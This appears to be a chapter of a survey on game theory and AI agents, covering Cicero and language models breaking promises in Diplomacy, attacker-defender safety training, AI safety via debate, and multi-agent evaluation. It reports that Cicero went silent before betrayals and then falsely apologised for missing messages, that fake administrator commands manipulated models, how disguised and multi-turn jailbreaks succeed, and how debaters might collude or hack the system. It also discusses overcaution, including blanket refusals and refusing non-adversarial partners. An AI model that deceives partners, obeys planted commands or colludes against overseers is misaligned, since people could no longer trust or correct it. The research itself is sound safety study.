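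Cicero could break its promises even if every message were honest when sent. Suppose Cicero truthfully tells England that it will support an English move. Germany then offers a better deal, and Cicero now plans to attack England instead. Cicero has not lied, but England is still relying on the promise. To avoid misleading England, Cicero would have to keep its promise or warn England that the plan has changed.

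The filters made Cicero unlikely to warn a player of an attack, because a warning would reduce the attack's value. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes the result in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero planned to betray a player, the language model wrote honest messages, the filters rejected them all, and Cicero went silent. On the next turn, it often apologised for not seeing the player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes it learned this excuse from people, who often make such excuses after going silent. Players often forgave Cicero and continued to cooperate, at least the first time.

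According to Park and colleagues, an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean it when making it and to uphold it afterwards. Cicero's design mainly addresses the first requirement. Its planning slightly favours moves that people would make after the same conversation, but people sometimes break promises too. The planning also doesn't account for how a betrayal will affect Cicero's relationships later in the game. To make Cicero keep its promises, the designers would have had to penalise broken promises in the planning or rule them out.

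Restricting messages also doesn't prevent deception through moves. Zijlstra recalls a game without messages in which Diplodocus repeatedly gave his units support they didn't need. He took this as an offer of friendship and lowered his defences, and Diplodocus then attacked him.

### How often Cicero broke its word

Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured deception and persuasion in 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The human players knew they were facing a computer and had ten minutes to negotiate each turn. They entered their planned orders before any conversation, then marked which of their own messages were lies and which of the messages they received they suspected were lies.

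A program then compared the messages with the final orders. It counted a broken commitment when a player agreed to a move and didn't make it, and a successful persuasion when a player adopted a suggested move that wasn't in the original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Messages the recipient thought were lies | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
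| Cicero to people | 0.76% | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| People to people | 1.5% | 7.1% | 21.1% |
| People to Cicero | 1.2% | not measured | 8.6% |

According to these figures, people broke commitments more often than Cicero did, but they suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. Their suspicions are weak evidence of lying, because they correctly identified only five lies in 2,276 messages from other people. They also became fairly good at recognising Cicero during a game, which may have made them more suspicious of it.

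The low rate of broken commitments doesn't refute Park and colleagues. About half of the cases the program flagged were false alarms, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It checks individual moves and looks back only one message, so it can miss a broken alliance or a deception that develops over a long conversation. The rates are also per message, and many messages contain no promise. The measurements suggest that Cicero broke specific promises about moves less often than people did, but they can't show that it was a more faithful ally.

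Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had had an equal chance. Copies of Cicero in the same game also shared habits, an advantage that the people didn't have. Still, Cicero averaged more supply centres than people did when playing each of the seven powers.

### Language models without special training

General-purpose language models can now play the full game from written instructions alone. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) describe a system that turns the board into text, lists the legal moves and lets models exchange messages before giving orders. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The score combined years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, followed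 by Kimi-K2 at 40.6, while the weakest model scored 29.4.

When instructed to play much more aggressively, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten instead of three. A model's behaviour under one set of instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how it will play under another.

To study betrayal, Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises in the messages of four models and check them against the next set of orders. The models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises overall:

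| Type of promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10–30% |
| To defend or not attack | 19–49% |
| To join an attack | 60–78% |
| To support another unit | 66–76% |

These rates are per promise, so they can't be compared with Cicero's rates per message. Some broken promises were probably mistakes, because the count includes failures to act and the models often gave invalid orders, especially when trying to support other units. GPT-4o's judgments were only moderately consistent when the researchers repeated them. The results show that these models were unreliable allies, but not how often they broke promises on purpose.

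In a test of persuasion, all the other powers began as Turkey's enemies, and Turkey had one round of messages to improve relations. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness rarely worked, while lies succeeded 11% of the time. Messages that posed as an administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time. The rules of a game can't prevent this kind of attack, because it exploits how language models treat instructions. However, all the recipients were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, and other models may be harder to fool.

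Negotiation does not always help the model that is good at it. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Diplomacy games with and without messages. In games with four agents, OpenAI's o1 finished with 17 supply centres without negotiation and 10 with it, while GPT-4o rose from 15 to 17. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conversations disrupted o1's planning. But a larger share of o1's moves and attacks succeeded when it could negotiate, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

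Another possibility is that o1 made peace with players it could otherwise have attacked. It sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one, and other players accepted two-thirds of its proposals. Duffy and colleagues suspect something similar about o3, which stayed on good terms with its neighbours as it grew. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages but by only 0.65 in games with them.

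### Planned betrayal in simpler games

Researchers can separate planned betrayal from error or a change of mind only if they know what a model intended before it made a promise. Shi, Zhang and colleagues recorded these intentions in *When Agents Lie* (2026), which tested three models in six repeated games. In each round, the models wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. When a model acted against its announcement, its private plan had usually already described the deviation.

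How often this happened depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word every time in Weakest Link but broke 61.9% of its announcements in Volunteer. In a typical weakest-link game, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest contribution, so breaking a promise to contribute also hurts the player who breaks it. In a typical volunteer's dilemma, one player has to give up some of its payoff to benefit everyone, and each would rather someone else did. A model's honesty in one game is therefore a poor guide to its honesty in another. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which tested nine models, makes the related point that an overall rate of lying does not allow meaningful comparisons between games or models.

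### Learning conventions from human text

Cicero and the language models avoid the worst coordination failure of self-play because strangers can understand their messages. The models that Liao and colleagues trained to divide items with people had the same advantage. But learning from human text doesn't make a model negotiate as people do, and later training can make it negotiate even less like them.

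Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, asked three small models to write the next message at 1,000 points in human games. The researchers compared how often people and models used eight tactics, such as proposing moves, building rapport and apologising. The model that differed most from people had been trained to reason in the style of a maths and coding model. Training the models on 18,420 messages from successful human negotiations brought all three closer to human style, but the researchers did not test whether the models then played better.

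Human text also includes the conventions people use to deceive each other. Cicero's excuse about an unseen message worked because a person might have said it. An agent that learns from people can therefore be both easier to cooperate with and better at misleading its partners.

People may also follow different conventions with a machine. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, players marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero (273) as deliberate lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other (45). The researchers suggest that players lied to Cicero more freely because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge.

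## Safety training modelled as a two-player zero-sum game

Some researchers also rely on the two-player guarantee when they train language models to be safe. They treat training as a two-player zero-sum game and hope that the trained model will be safe whoever it interacts with. In one approach, an attacker writes prompts to draw out harmful answers, and a defender tries to answer them safely. In another, two models debate a question in front of a judge.

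### An attacker and a defender

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model as both attacker and defender. In this method, called Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request and the defender answers the new version. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Another model judges each exchange, and both roles learn from the result.

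The researchers prove a theorem about a simplified version of this game. An unsafe answer has a rating of −1, and a safe one has a rating between 0 and 1. The defender tries to raise the average rating and the attacker tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe, including prompts the attacker never sends. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender would answer some prompt unsafely.
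2. An attacker who always sent that prompt would bring the average rating down to −1.
3. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as this, so the average rating at equilibrium must be −1.
4. A defender that refused every request would average at least 0 against the same attacker.
5. The defender could therefore gain by switching, so this wasn't an equilibrium.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires only an approximate equilibrium. If neither player could gain more than e by switching strategies, the defender averages at least −e, and no single prompt can bring the average below −2e. But e must cover every possible attacker, not just the one in training. In Go, a specially trained opponent found weaknesses in KataGo that self-play had missed.

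Step 3 requires strictly opposed rewards. An attacker that also wanted something else might not send the prompt that does the most damage.

The theorem also covers only what the judge rates as safe. If the judge fails to detect some kind of harm, a defender at equilibrium may still cause it, and training may even favour answers that cause it. Liu and colleagues checked for this by evaluating the trained models with other judges and still found improvements.

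Step 4 requires refusal to be safe for every prompt. The rating doesn't have to be exactly zero, as long as refusing always scores higher than an unsafe answer.

Finally, the harm must be visible in a single prompt and its answer. Ma, Yang and colleagues had already argued in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) that looking at single exchanges misses dangers that develop over a conversation. The theorem can cover a whole conversation if the judge rates all of it, but training then has to cover many more possibilities.

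### How well the training works

Liu and colleagues trained five models and tested them on 14 benchmarks. Self-RedTeam reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95%. That figure comes from plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 3.1-8B, which rarely succeeded to begin with: their success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Disguised requests and attacks over several turns remained much more successful:

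| Model | Plain requests, before and after | Disguised requests, before and after | Attacks over several turns, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.2%, 0.5% | 86.6%, 53.9% | 88%, 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.7%, 0.2% | 86.4%, 48.9% | 88%, 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.2%, 0.0% | 74.2%, 37.2% | 76%, 66% |

By the end of training, the defender almost always gave harmless answers to attacks from its own copy. The results in the table show that it was still far from being safe against all attackers.

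There is still good evidence that self-play helps, even though there isn't good evidence for the guarantee. Disguised requests to the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play, compared with 50.5% when the model was trained on a fixed set of attacks instead.

### Rewards outside the theorem

In practice, both players also earn rewards for following a set format, and the attacker earns one for preserving the original request's intent. These rewards make the game general-sum, so Liu and colleagues treat them as substitutes for strict rules. If the players could use only strategies that obey the rules, the remaining payoffs would be zero-sum and the theorem would apply. Large enough penalties for breaking the rules approximate this restriction, with a limited error.

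Step 4 of this argument relies on a defender that refuses everything, but the rules forbid the defender from refusing harmless requests. The proof would need a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses every harmful request and safely answers every harmless one. This is a stronger assumption, because the defender has to be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The guarantee would also cover only attackers who obey the rules.

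In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training shouldn't be zero-sum, because an attacker that gains from any bad answer can win by making the defender write gibberish. Instead, they reward the attacker for getting the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. They also use separate models for the two roles, because they consider a model that can write harmful attacks unsafe as a defender.

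### A guarantee for every answer

Liu and colleagues' proof treats the defender's answer to a prompt as fixed, but language models usually choose their answers partly at random. Suppose a defender answers a prompt unsafely a quarter of the time, earning a rating of −1, and gets the top rating of 1 otherwise. Its average rating is −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5, which meets the theorem's standard despite the unsafe answers.

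*MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using a stricter kind of equilibrium. In a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, the defender makes the best response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker would never send. If refusing is always safe, the best available rating for any prompt is at least 0. A defender that sometimes gave a lower-rated answer could raise its average rating by dropping that answer. Every answer the defender might give therefore has the best available rating and is safe.

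This proof doesn't use the attacker's payoff, so the game doesn't have to be zero-sum. But the theorem assumes that the defender responds perfectly to every prompt, which is the hardest part to achieve. The attacker matters in practice because it looks for prompts that the defender handles badly, and training can then correct those responses.

MAGIC trains separate models as attacker and defender. In Wen and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, disguised requests succeeded 19.8% of the time after this training, compared with 44.2% after Self-RedTeam and 70.1% before either kind of training. At least one of ten multi-turn attempts still succeeded for 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9%.

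### Debate as a zero-sum game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two models to debate questions whose answers are too complicated for a person to check directly. The models state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins while the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, the researchers hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium.

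Counting prime numbers is an example. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million, and the judge can only add numbers and check whether a single number is prime. Alice also gives the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

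Irving and colleagues prove that, with optimal play, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in *PSPACE*. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, even if the calculation takes exponentially long.

However, training may not produce optimal play. The researchers knew of no theory explaining why self-play should reach it reliably. Debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) proposes minimising regret, which would bring the debaters' average strategies to an equilibrium. But keeping regret low across all possible arguments is itself hard.

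### Debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, a dishonest debater can hide a flaw that nobody can find. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She splits her argument into claims that the number has no factors in one range, none in the next, and so on. Bob can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but he can't tell which claim is false without finding a factor, which may be infeasible.

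Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. However, the method requires the debaters to be able to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check.

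*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by giving Bob an easier task. He estimates the probability that each part of Alice's argument is true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then gains by showing that one of his estimates is too high or too low. If she can't find the flaw either, she gains little by hiding it.

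The July 2026 corrected version of this paper proves that when Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds, Alice answers correctly at equilibrium with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small allowance for error. The theorem assumes that Alice can answer every part of her argument correctly and that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't overturn the conclusion.

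Debate could also save the judge a lot of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge can check a computation with a million logic gates by reading about 23 bits, if the honest debater plays optimally.

All of these guarantees assume that one debater is honest. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) call this a strong assumption in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* Designers rely on the zero-sum rewards to produce an honest debater. Irving and colleagues warn that rewarding both debaters for seeming honest would make the game general-sum, and both debaters could then benefit from agreeing on a lie.

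### When the model works among many agents

A deployed model may deal with many people and other AI agents. Having more senders doesn't by itself weaken the theorem in MAGIC. A defender that answers every prompt safely does so no matter who wrote the prompt, even if several senders planned it together. If they all write in one conversation, the whole conversation counts as the prompt. In practice, though, training with a single attacker may never produce the prompts that a group would write.

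Requests that are harmless alone but harmful together are a more serious problem. Suppose a dangerous task requires two pieces of information that each have ordinary uses. Two people each ask for one piece in separate conversations, then combine the answers. The judge correctly rates each answer as safe, so a better judge of single exchanges wouldn't help. To prevent the harm, the judge would have to rate the combined effect of the answers, and the model would need access to what its copies had told other people.

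Refusing to deal with partners who are not adversaries can cause harm. Suppose an AI agent arranges medicine deliveries with several hospitals' agents. If it stops replying whenever a message looks suspicious, patients may go without treatment. Both attacker–defender theorems require a response that is certain to be safe, and in this case the agent has none. Training against an attacker also gives the agent no practice in learning its partners' conventions.

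Copies of the same model may play both sides of the game. A prompt that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others, so they may be poor at catching each other's mistakes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that such a shared blind spot explains why self-play left KataGo open to attack.

In debate, copies might also share an interest outside the game. Irving and colleagues consider a debater that hacks the system so that both sides win every time. Its opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but would have no reason to if it preferred the result of the hack.

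### Treating everyone else as one adversary

The designer can answer these objections by treating the situation as a game between the model and a single imaginary adversary who controls all the other agents, including the model's partners and copies. The model's maxmin strategy in this game guarantees the designer a minimum average payoff, however many other agents there are. The guarantee holds whether or not those agents are hostile, and even if they coordinate, as the two players who share a coin do in the majority game.

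This reply is enough for some kinds of harm. If the designer only wants the model never to write a certain kind of text, the model can comply no matter what anyone else does. But the payoff must include all the harms that matter, and the adversary is hard to train against because there are so many combinations of requests. If five senders can each make 1,000 different requests, there are 10^15 combinations.

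When the outcome depends on other agents, the guaranteed payoff may be too low to be useful, as it is for a Diplomacy player facing six hostile powers. In the example with two pieces of information, a model that can't see its other conversations can rule out the harm only by always refusing to give one of the pieces, even if almost everyone who asks for it has an ordinary use for it.

Players who prepare for the worst also give up the benefits of cooperation, as the two people sharing an internet connection do when both choose the defective software.

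Excessive caution is a practical problem for language models as well. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations. Latent adversarial training almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1-8B, but it also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. With Self-RedTeam, the model answered about 95% of harmless requests.

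Self-RedTeam avoids most unnecessary refusals by rewarding the defender for answering harmless requests. This works when the judge can tell from a single request whether it is harmless. If one adversary might have sent all the requests, any of them could be part of a harmful plan, and rewarding the defender for each answer separately no longer protects against the worst case.

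## Testing an agent that will meet unknown others

Outside two-player zero-sum games, a guarantee that covers every possible adversary is often too weak to be useful, so developers also need tests. The results are harder to interpret than in two-player zero-sum games, where developers can rank agents by exploitability alone, which measures how far an agent's average payoff can fall below the value of the game. No single number ranks agents in this way when there are more players or when payoffs aren't strictly opposed.

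### Exploitability with more than two players

Anthony and colleagues define an agent's exploitability as the margin by which a best-responding adversary would beat a population of its copies. In Diplomacy, one adversary plays against six copies.

In the majority game, three players each choose 0 or 1. The odd one out loses 1 and the other two win 1/2 each. An adversary facing two agents that always choose 0 does best by also choosing 0, which earns it nothing, so "always choose 0" has an exploitability of zero. But it loses 1 per round if both other players choose 1. Flipping a coin also has an exploitability of zero, and it loses at most 1/2 per round on average. Two strategies with the same exploitability can therefore have different worst-case losses.

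The adversary in this test controls one seat and tries to raise its own payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, its gain is the agent's loss. With more players, low exploitability only means that no player gains much by deviating alone. High exploitability doesn't measure how much one agent can lose either, because the loss is spread over all the copies of the agent. The strongest exploiters that Anthony and colleagues found scored 48% against six copies of their target, but six players all trying to hurt one agent could do much more damage.

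### One game, two pools

Suppose Alice's two opponents in the majority game come at random from a large pool in which 70% of agents always choose 0 and the rest always choose 1. Both opponents choose 0 with probability 0.49, they differ with probability 0.42, and both choose 1 with probability 0.09. Her average payoffs are:

- always choosing 0: 0.49 × 0 + 0.42 × 1/2 − 0.09 × 1 = 0.12
- always choosing 1: −0.49 × 1 + 0.42 × 1/2 + 0.09 × 0 = −0.28

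If only 30% of the pool always choose 0, the two results swap:

| Alice's strategy | 70% of the pool choose 0 | 30% of the pool choose 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| Always 1 | −0.28 | 0.12 |
| Coin flip | −0.08 | −0.08 |

Whether "always 0" or "always 1" is the better agent depends on the pool. The coin flip has the highest secured payoff of the three, but it loses money in both pools. Playing a million more rounds in the first pool would make the 0.12 estimate more precise but would provide no information about the second pool.

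### Copies, outsiders and mixed pools

One common test puts a single newcomer among copies of another agent. Anthony and colleagues interpret the result as evolutionary biologists might, asking whether the newcomer could "invade" the population. If the newcomer scores more than an even share, agents like it would tend to spread wherever people copy what works.

The reverse test, with one of the original agents among copies of the newcomer, is just as important. A lone "always 1" agent looks weak because it loses 1 per round to two "always 0" agents, but a lone "always 0" agent loses just as much to two "always 1" agents. Only the two tests together show that the agents have incompatible conventions, as DORA's one-against-six scores did in Diplomacy. Even together, the tests cover only the extremes and don't show what happens when one agent fills three seats and the other fills four.

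Cross-play applies this idea to agents from separate runs of the same training method. The runs differ only by chance, so a low score points to habits the agents picked up arbitrarily. A high score is weaker evidence, because agents trained with the same method or data may share habits that strangers lack. For example, some Hanabi agents did very well in cross-play but badly with a bot that follows human conventions.

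In a mixed pool, the other seats go to agents drawn at random from a varied population. The choice of population can change the conclusion. When Anthony and colleagues tested their agents among copies of DipNet, which imitates people, the scores soon stopped rising, but among a mixture of 15 agents from variants of their own method, the scores kept improving throughout training. A developer who used only the first test might have stopped training too early.

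Bakhtin and colleagues tested BRBot, DORA and both versions of Diplodocus in a mixed pool of AI agents as well as among people. Results in the pool predicted the ranking among people quite well, except for the two versions of Diplodocus, which were too close to separate. They predicted SearchBot's performance poorly. It scored only 7% in the pool but had earlier scored well above an even share in anonymous games with people.

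An average over a mixed pool also hides bad encounters. "Always 0" earns an average of 0.12 per round in the first majority-game pool, but its payoff is -1 in 9% of rounds.

### Training an opponent to beat the agent

All of these tests use existing opponents. To find weaknesses that those opponents don't exploit, researchers can hold the agent fixed and train or compute an opponent to beat it, as they did with KataGo.

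Anthony and colleagues' exploiter samples some possible orders and picks the ones with the best estimated result, as the agents did in training, so it doesn't need a long training run. The strongest version had access to the target, drawing some of its options from the target's strategy and using the target's estimates of positions. Its score of 48% is a lower bound on what a perfect exploiter could achieve.

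People had learned to exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games, so the researchers also measured *few-shot exploitability*, which is how well an exploiter does when it sees only a few samples of the target's likely orders. The exploiter takes its options from a model that imitates people and its estimates from a separate training run. Few-shot exploitability fell during training, so the agents became harder to beat for an opponent that knew little about them. The score of the strongest exploiter, which knew a lot about them, barely changed.

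The few-shot test only approximates a human opponent. A person learns from previous games, whereas this exploiter gets samples of what the agent would do in the current position.

Neither exploiter measures the agent's worst case, because each tries to win and controls only one seat. To estimate the worst case, researchers would have to train all the other players together to lower the agent's payoff. In Diplomacy, this would probably bring any agent's score close to zero, so the test wouldn't separate good agents from bad ones. Limiting the number of hostile players, or what they know, would make the test more informative.

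### Opponents who coordinate

Testing opponents one at a time can't show what they will do together. In the earlier pool, each opponent chooses 0 with probability 0.7. Bob and Candy could instead use a shared random signal to both choose 0 with probability 0.7 and both choose 1 otherwise. Each would still choose 0 as often as before, but the average payoff of "always 0" would fall from 0.12 to −0.30.

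Coordination can also help Alice. If Bob and Candy never choose 1 at the same time, they both choose 0 in 40% of rounds and differ in the other 60%, so "always 0" earns 0.30. The same strategy can therefore average anywhere from −0.30 to 0.30, even if Bob and Candy each choose 1 equally often in every case. To detect this, a test has to vary the correlation between the opponents' choices while keeping each opponent's frequencies fixed.

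Whether the new players can correlate their choices also affects how to read a vulnerability figure. MacQueen and Wright's definition assumes they can't. This makes no difference if those players might do anything, but if the evaluator considers only opponents who choose 0 seventy percent of the time, the figure leaves out most of the danger.

### Held-out partners

In supervised learning, researchers test a model on examples it didn't see in training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) applies the same principle to other players. Agents can train without limit in a game's environment, but they meet the test's other players, called the *background population*, only during the test. The suite has more than 80 such scenarios, which involve two to sixteen players and include competition, coordination and social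 dilemmas.

Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. It doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or soon become the majority, and the share could change from day to day. Melting Pot therefore varies the mix:

- In *resident* mode, the tested agents outnumber the background players. This shows whether their cooperation survives a few unfamiliar players.
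- In *visitor* mode, the background players are the majority, and the tested agents may have to work out and follow existing conventions.
- In *universalization* mode, every player is a copy of one tested agent. This shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

The main score is the tested agents' average payoff, but Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the background players' average payoff and how equally payoffs are distributed among them. An agent that does well by harming everyone else would then not look successful.

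They found that training agents to maximise the group's total reward, an apparently sensible remedy, often left them less robust to unfamiliar players than training them to maximise their own reward. An agent that learns to be generous among generous copies of itself may get little practice with other kinds of players.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps this design, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extends it to language models. It reports on a 2024 contest in which entrants wrote the code around a language model, such as its memory, for five kinds of social situation, including haggling, choosing a pub with friends and organising workers to act together. The final scenarios were new to the entrants. The agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade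 others or enforce norms.

The contest ranked agents by Elo on the new scenarios, then had the five best play one another to decide the winner, so the final result depended on which other agents had qualified. The organisers also chose only scenarios where an agent does well by finding opportunities for mutual gain. A high score therefore doesn't show that the agent would recognise when it should refuse to cooperate.

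Testing an agent with held-out partners comes closest of these tests to the real problem, but the designers still have to invent the partners. In Melting Pot, the tested agents also can't learn during the test. A good result shows that an agent copes with these partners when it first meets them, but it doesn't bound the agent's losses with others.

### How ratings depend on the pool

Most public rankings reduce results like these to one rating per agent. In the Elo system, if two agents have ratings A and B, the first should win with probability:

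1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A 200-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. The Elo formula assumes that each agent has a single strength, so it cannot represent cycles such as rock-paper-scissors.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena, a current ranking of this kind that rates 39 language models from 147,015 matches in ten games. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 is third with 356. This gap suggests that Gemini would win about 60% of games between the two.

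Every game in Game Arena has two sides. In the two team games, copies of one model fill both seats on a team, so no model is tested with a different model as its teammate. One of the ten games is a negotiation in which both players gain from a deal, but the ranking records only a win, a loss or a draw, not how much the two players gained together. Plomecka and colleagues leave broader coverage of games with more parties and mixed motives to future work.

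The ratings depend on the pool of models and the set of games. The ranking stayed fairly stable when the pool grew from 23 models to 39, and none of the 15 models whose entries stayed the same moved by more than one place relative to the others. But similar ratings can hide large differences between games. In the original pool, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than four points apart, although Opus won their matches in most of the board games and Sol beat it 118–82 at poker.

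Adding copies of an agent can change a ranking even if every agent behaves as before. In a majority-game pool with 21 agents that always choose 0 and nine that always choose 1, the first group ranks higher. Adding 40 more copies of "always 1" cuts the share of "always 0" from 70% to 30%, and the second group then ranks higher.

In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a similar problem with duplicate questions. They compared 17 language models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top model did badly. By the time they had added 250 copies, that model had fallen well down the Elo ranking. They also simulated developers who kept releasing whichever new model had the highest Elo rating. The models became specialised in the skill that the original prompts tested most often.

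### Ratings that ignore duplicates

*Nash averaging* uses game theory to make ratings *clone-invariant*, meaning that adding a copy of an agent changes nobody's rating. Two imaginary players each choose an agent from the pool to play for them. The method finds an equilibrium of this game and rates each agent by its average payoff against the equilibrium mixture.

In a pool of one rock player, eight paper players and one scissors player, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, scissors averages 0.7 against the whole pool, paper 0 and rock −0.7. At equilibrium, the eight paper players together get a third of the probability, the same as a single paper player would, so all three strategies are rated 0.

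Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. Elsewhere, the agents' ratings would depend on which equilibrium the method selected, and adding a copy could change the selection. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, solve this with coarse correlated equilibria, which linear programming can find for any number of players. If σ is such an equilibrium, the rating of choosing agent a′ for player i is:

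average of [uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)], with a drawn from σ

This is the player's gain from always using a′ while the others follow the equilibrium. The method selects the strictest equilibrium, where the largest of these gains is as low as possible, then repeats this for the remaining agents. The resulting ratings are unique and clone-invariant, and an agent that is never worse than another always rates at least as high.

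In the majority game's strictest equilibrium, all three players choose 0 in half the rounds and all three choose 1 in the other half. A player who always chose 0, or always chose 1, would then lose one point in half the rounds. Both strategies therefore have a rating of −1/2, regardless of the pool.

This tie is reasonable if the number of copies of each agent depends only on who happened to enter the tournament. But if 70% of the agents on a real network always choose 0, a developer needs to know that, and a clone-invariant rating discards it. Such ratings protect a leaderboard from manipulation, but they don't predict how an agent will do in a particular population.

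Liu and colleagues instead choose an equilibrium using a measure of variety that counts identical options as one. The top model stayed first in their ratings even after they added 500 hostile prompts. The guarantee does not hold for near-duplicates, although the rankings changed only gradually. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) addresses near-duplicates with clone-robust weights for any collection of items that has a measure of distance between them.

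Evaluation methods based on voting theory treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Some voting rules ensure that adding a copy of an agent can't change the outcome among the others. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) deliberately doesn't extend this protection to duplicate tasks, because the number of votes is a useful way to show how much a task matters. It also warns that Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. Liu and colleagues object that protection against duplicate agents alone isn't enough when anyone can submit prompts.

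Elo remains hard to beat for ordinary purposes. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared how quickly different methods recover a correct ranking from limited data. Elo was consistently reliable despite its known theoretical flaws. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a method based on voting theory, did about as well on artificial data and significantly better on results from Atari games. These experiments assume that a correct ranking exists, which is reasonable for agents that play Atari games alone but false for the majority game.

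### What a test report has to state

A score for a deployed agent is therefore incomplete unless it comes with four facts about the test. The evaluations below differ on all of them:

| Test | Who the others were | Could they coordinate or adapt? | Copies of the agent | Whose payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus at six-player poker | Five professionals | Could adapt, but had little reason to coordinate | One | Pluribus's |
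| Diplodocus among people | Six people, from beginners to experts | Could adapt, but didn't know which player was the agent | One | The agent's |
| Game Arena, two-player games | One other language model | Could adapt within a match | One | A win, loss or draw |
| Melting Pot, visitor mode | Separately trained agents | Could react to the tested agents | A minority of players | The tested agents', and optionally the others' |

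A useful description of the other players includes how they learned, whether they share training data with the tested agent, and how often each type appeared. "Human players" or "other AI agents" is too vague. If the developer doesn't know the real mix, reporting a range of results is more honest than reporting one average. For "always 0" in the majority game, the report could give 0.12 in one pool and −0.28 in the other, and add that coordinated opponents can reduce the 0.12 to −0.30.

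Opponents' ability to adapt matters most when an agent stays in use for a long time without changing. Such an agent may face the same people thousands of times, but a test of a few games gives opponents little chance to find a weakness. The test report should therefore state how many games each opponent played and whether opponents could study game records or share what they learned.

The number of copies of an agent in use can change after testing. A product may start out rare and become the most common agent in its market, as in Leibo and colleagues' example of self-driving cars. Testing one copy among unfamiliar agents doesn't cover that situation, and neither does testing copies only with each other.

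Finally, an agent's own payoff can rise because others lose. In the first majority-game pool, "always 0" gains 0.12 per round, and its two opponents together lose the same amount. A company might reasonably call this a good result for its customer, but a regulator checking whether the agent was harmless would also need the opponents' payoffs.

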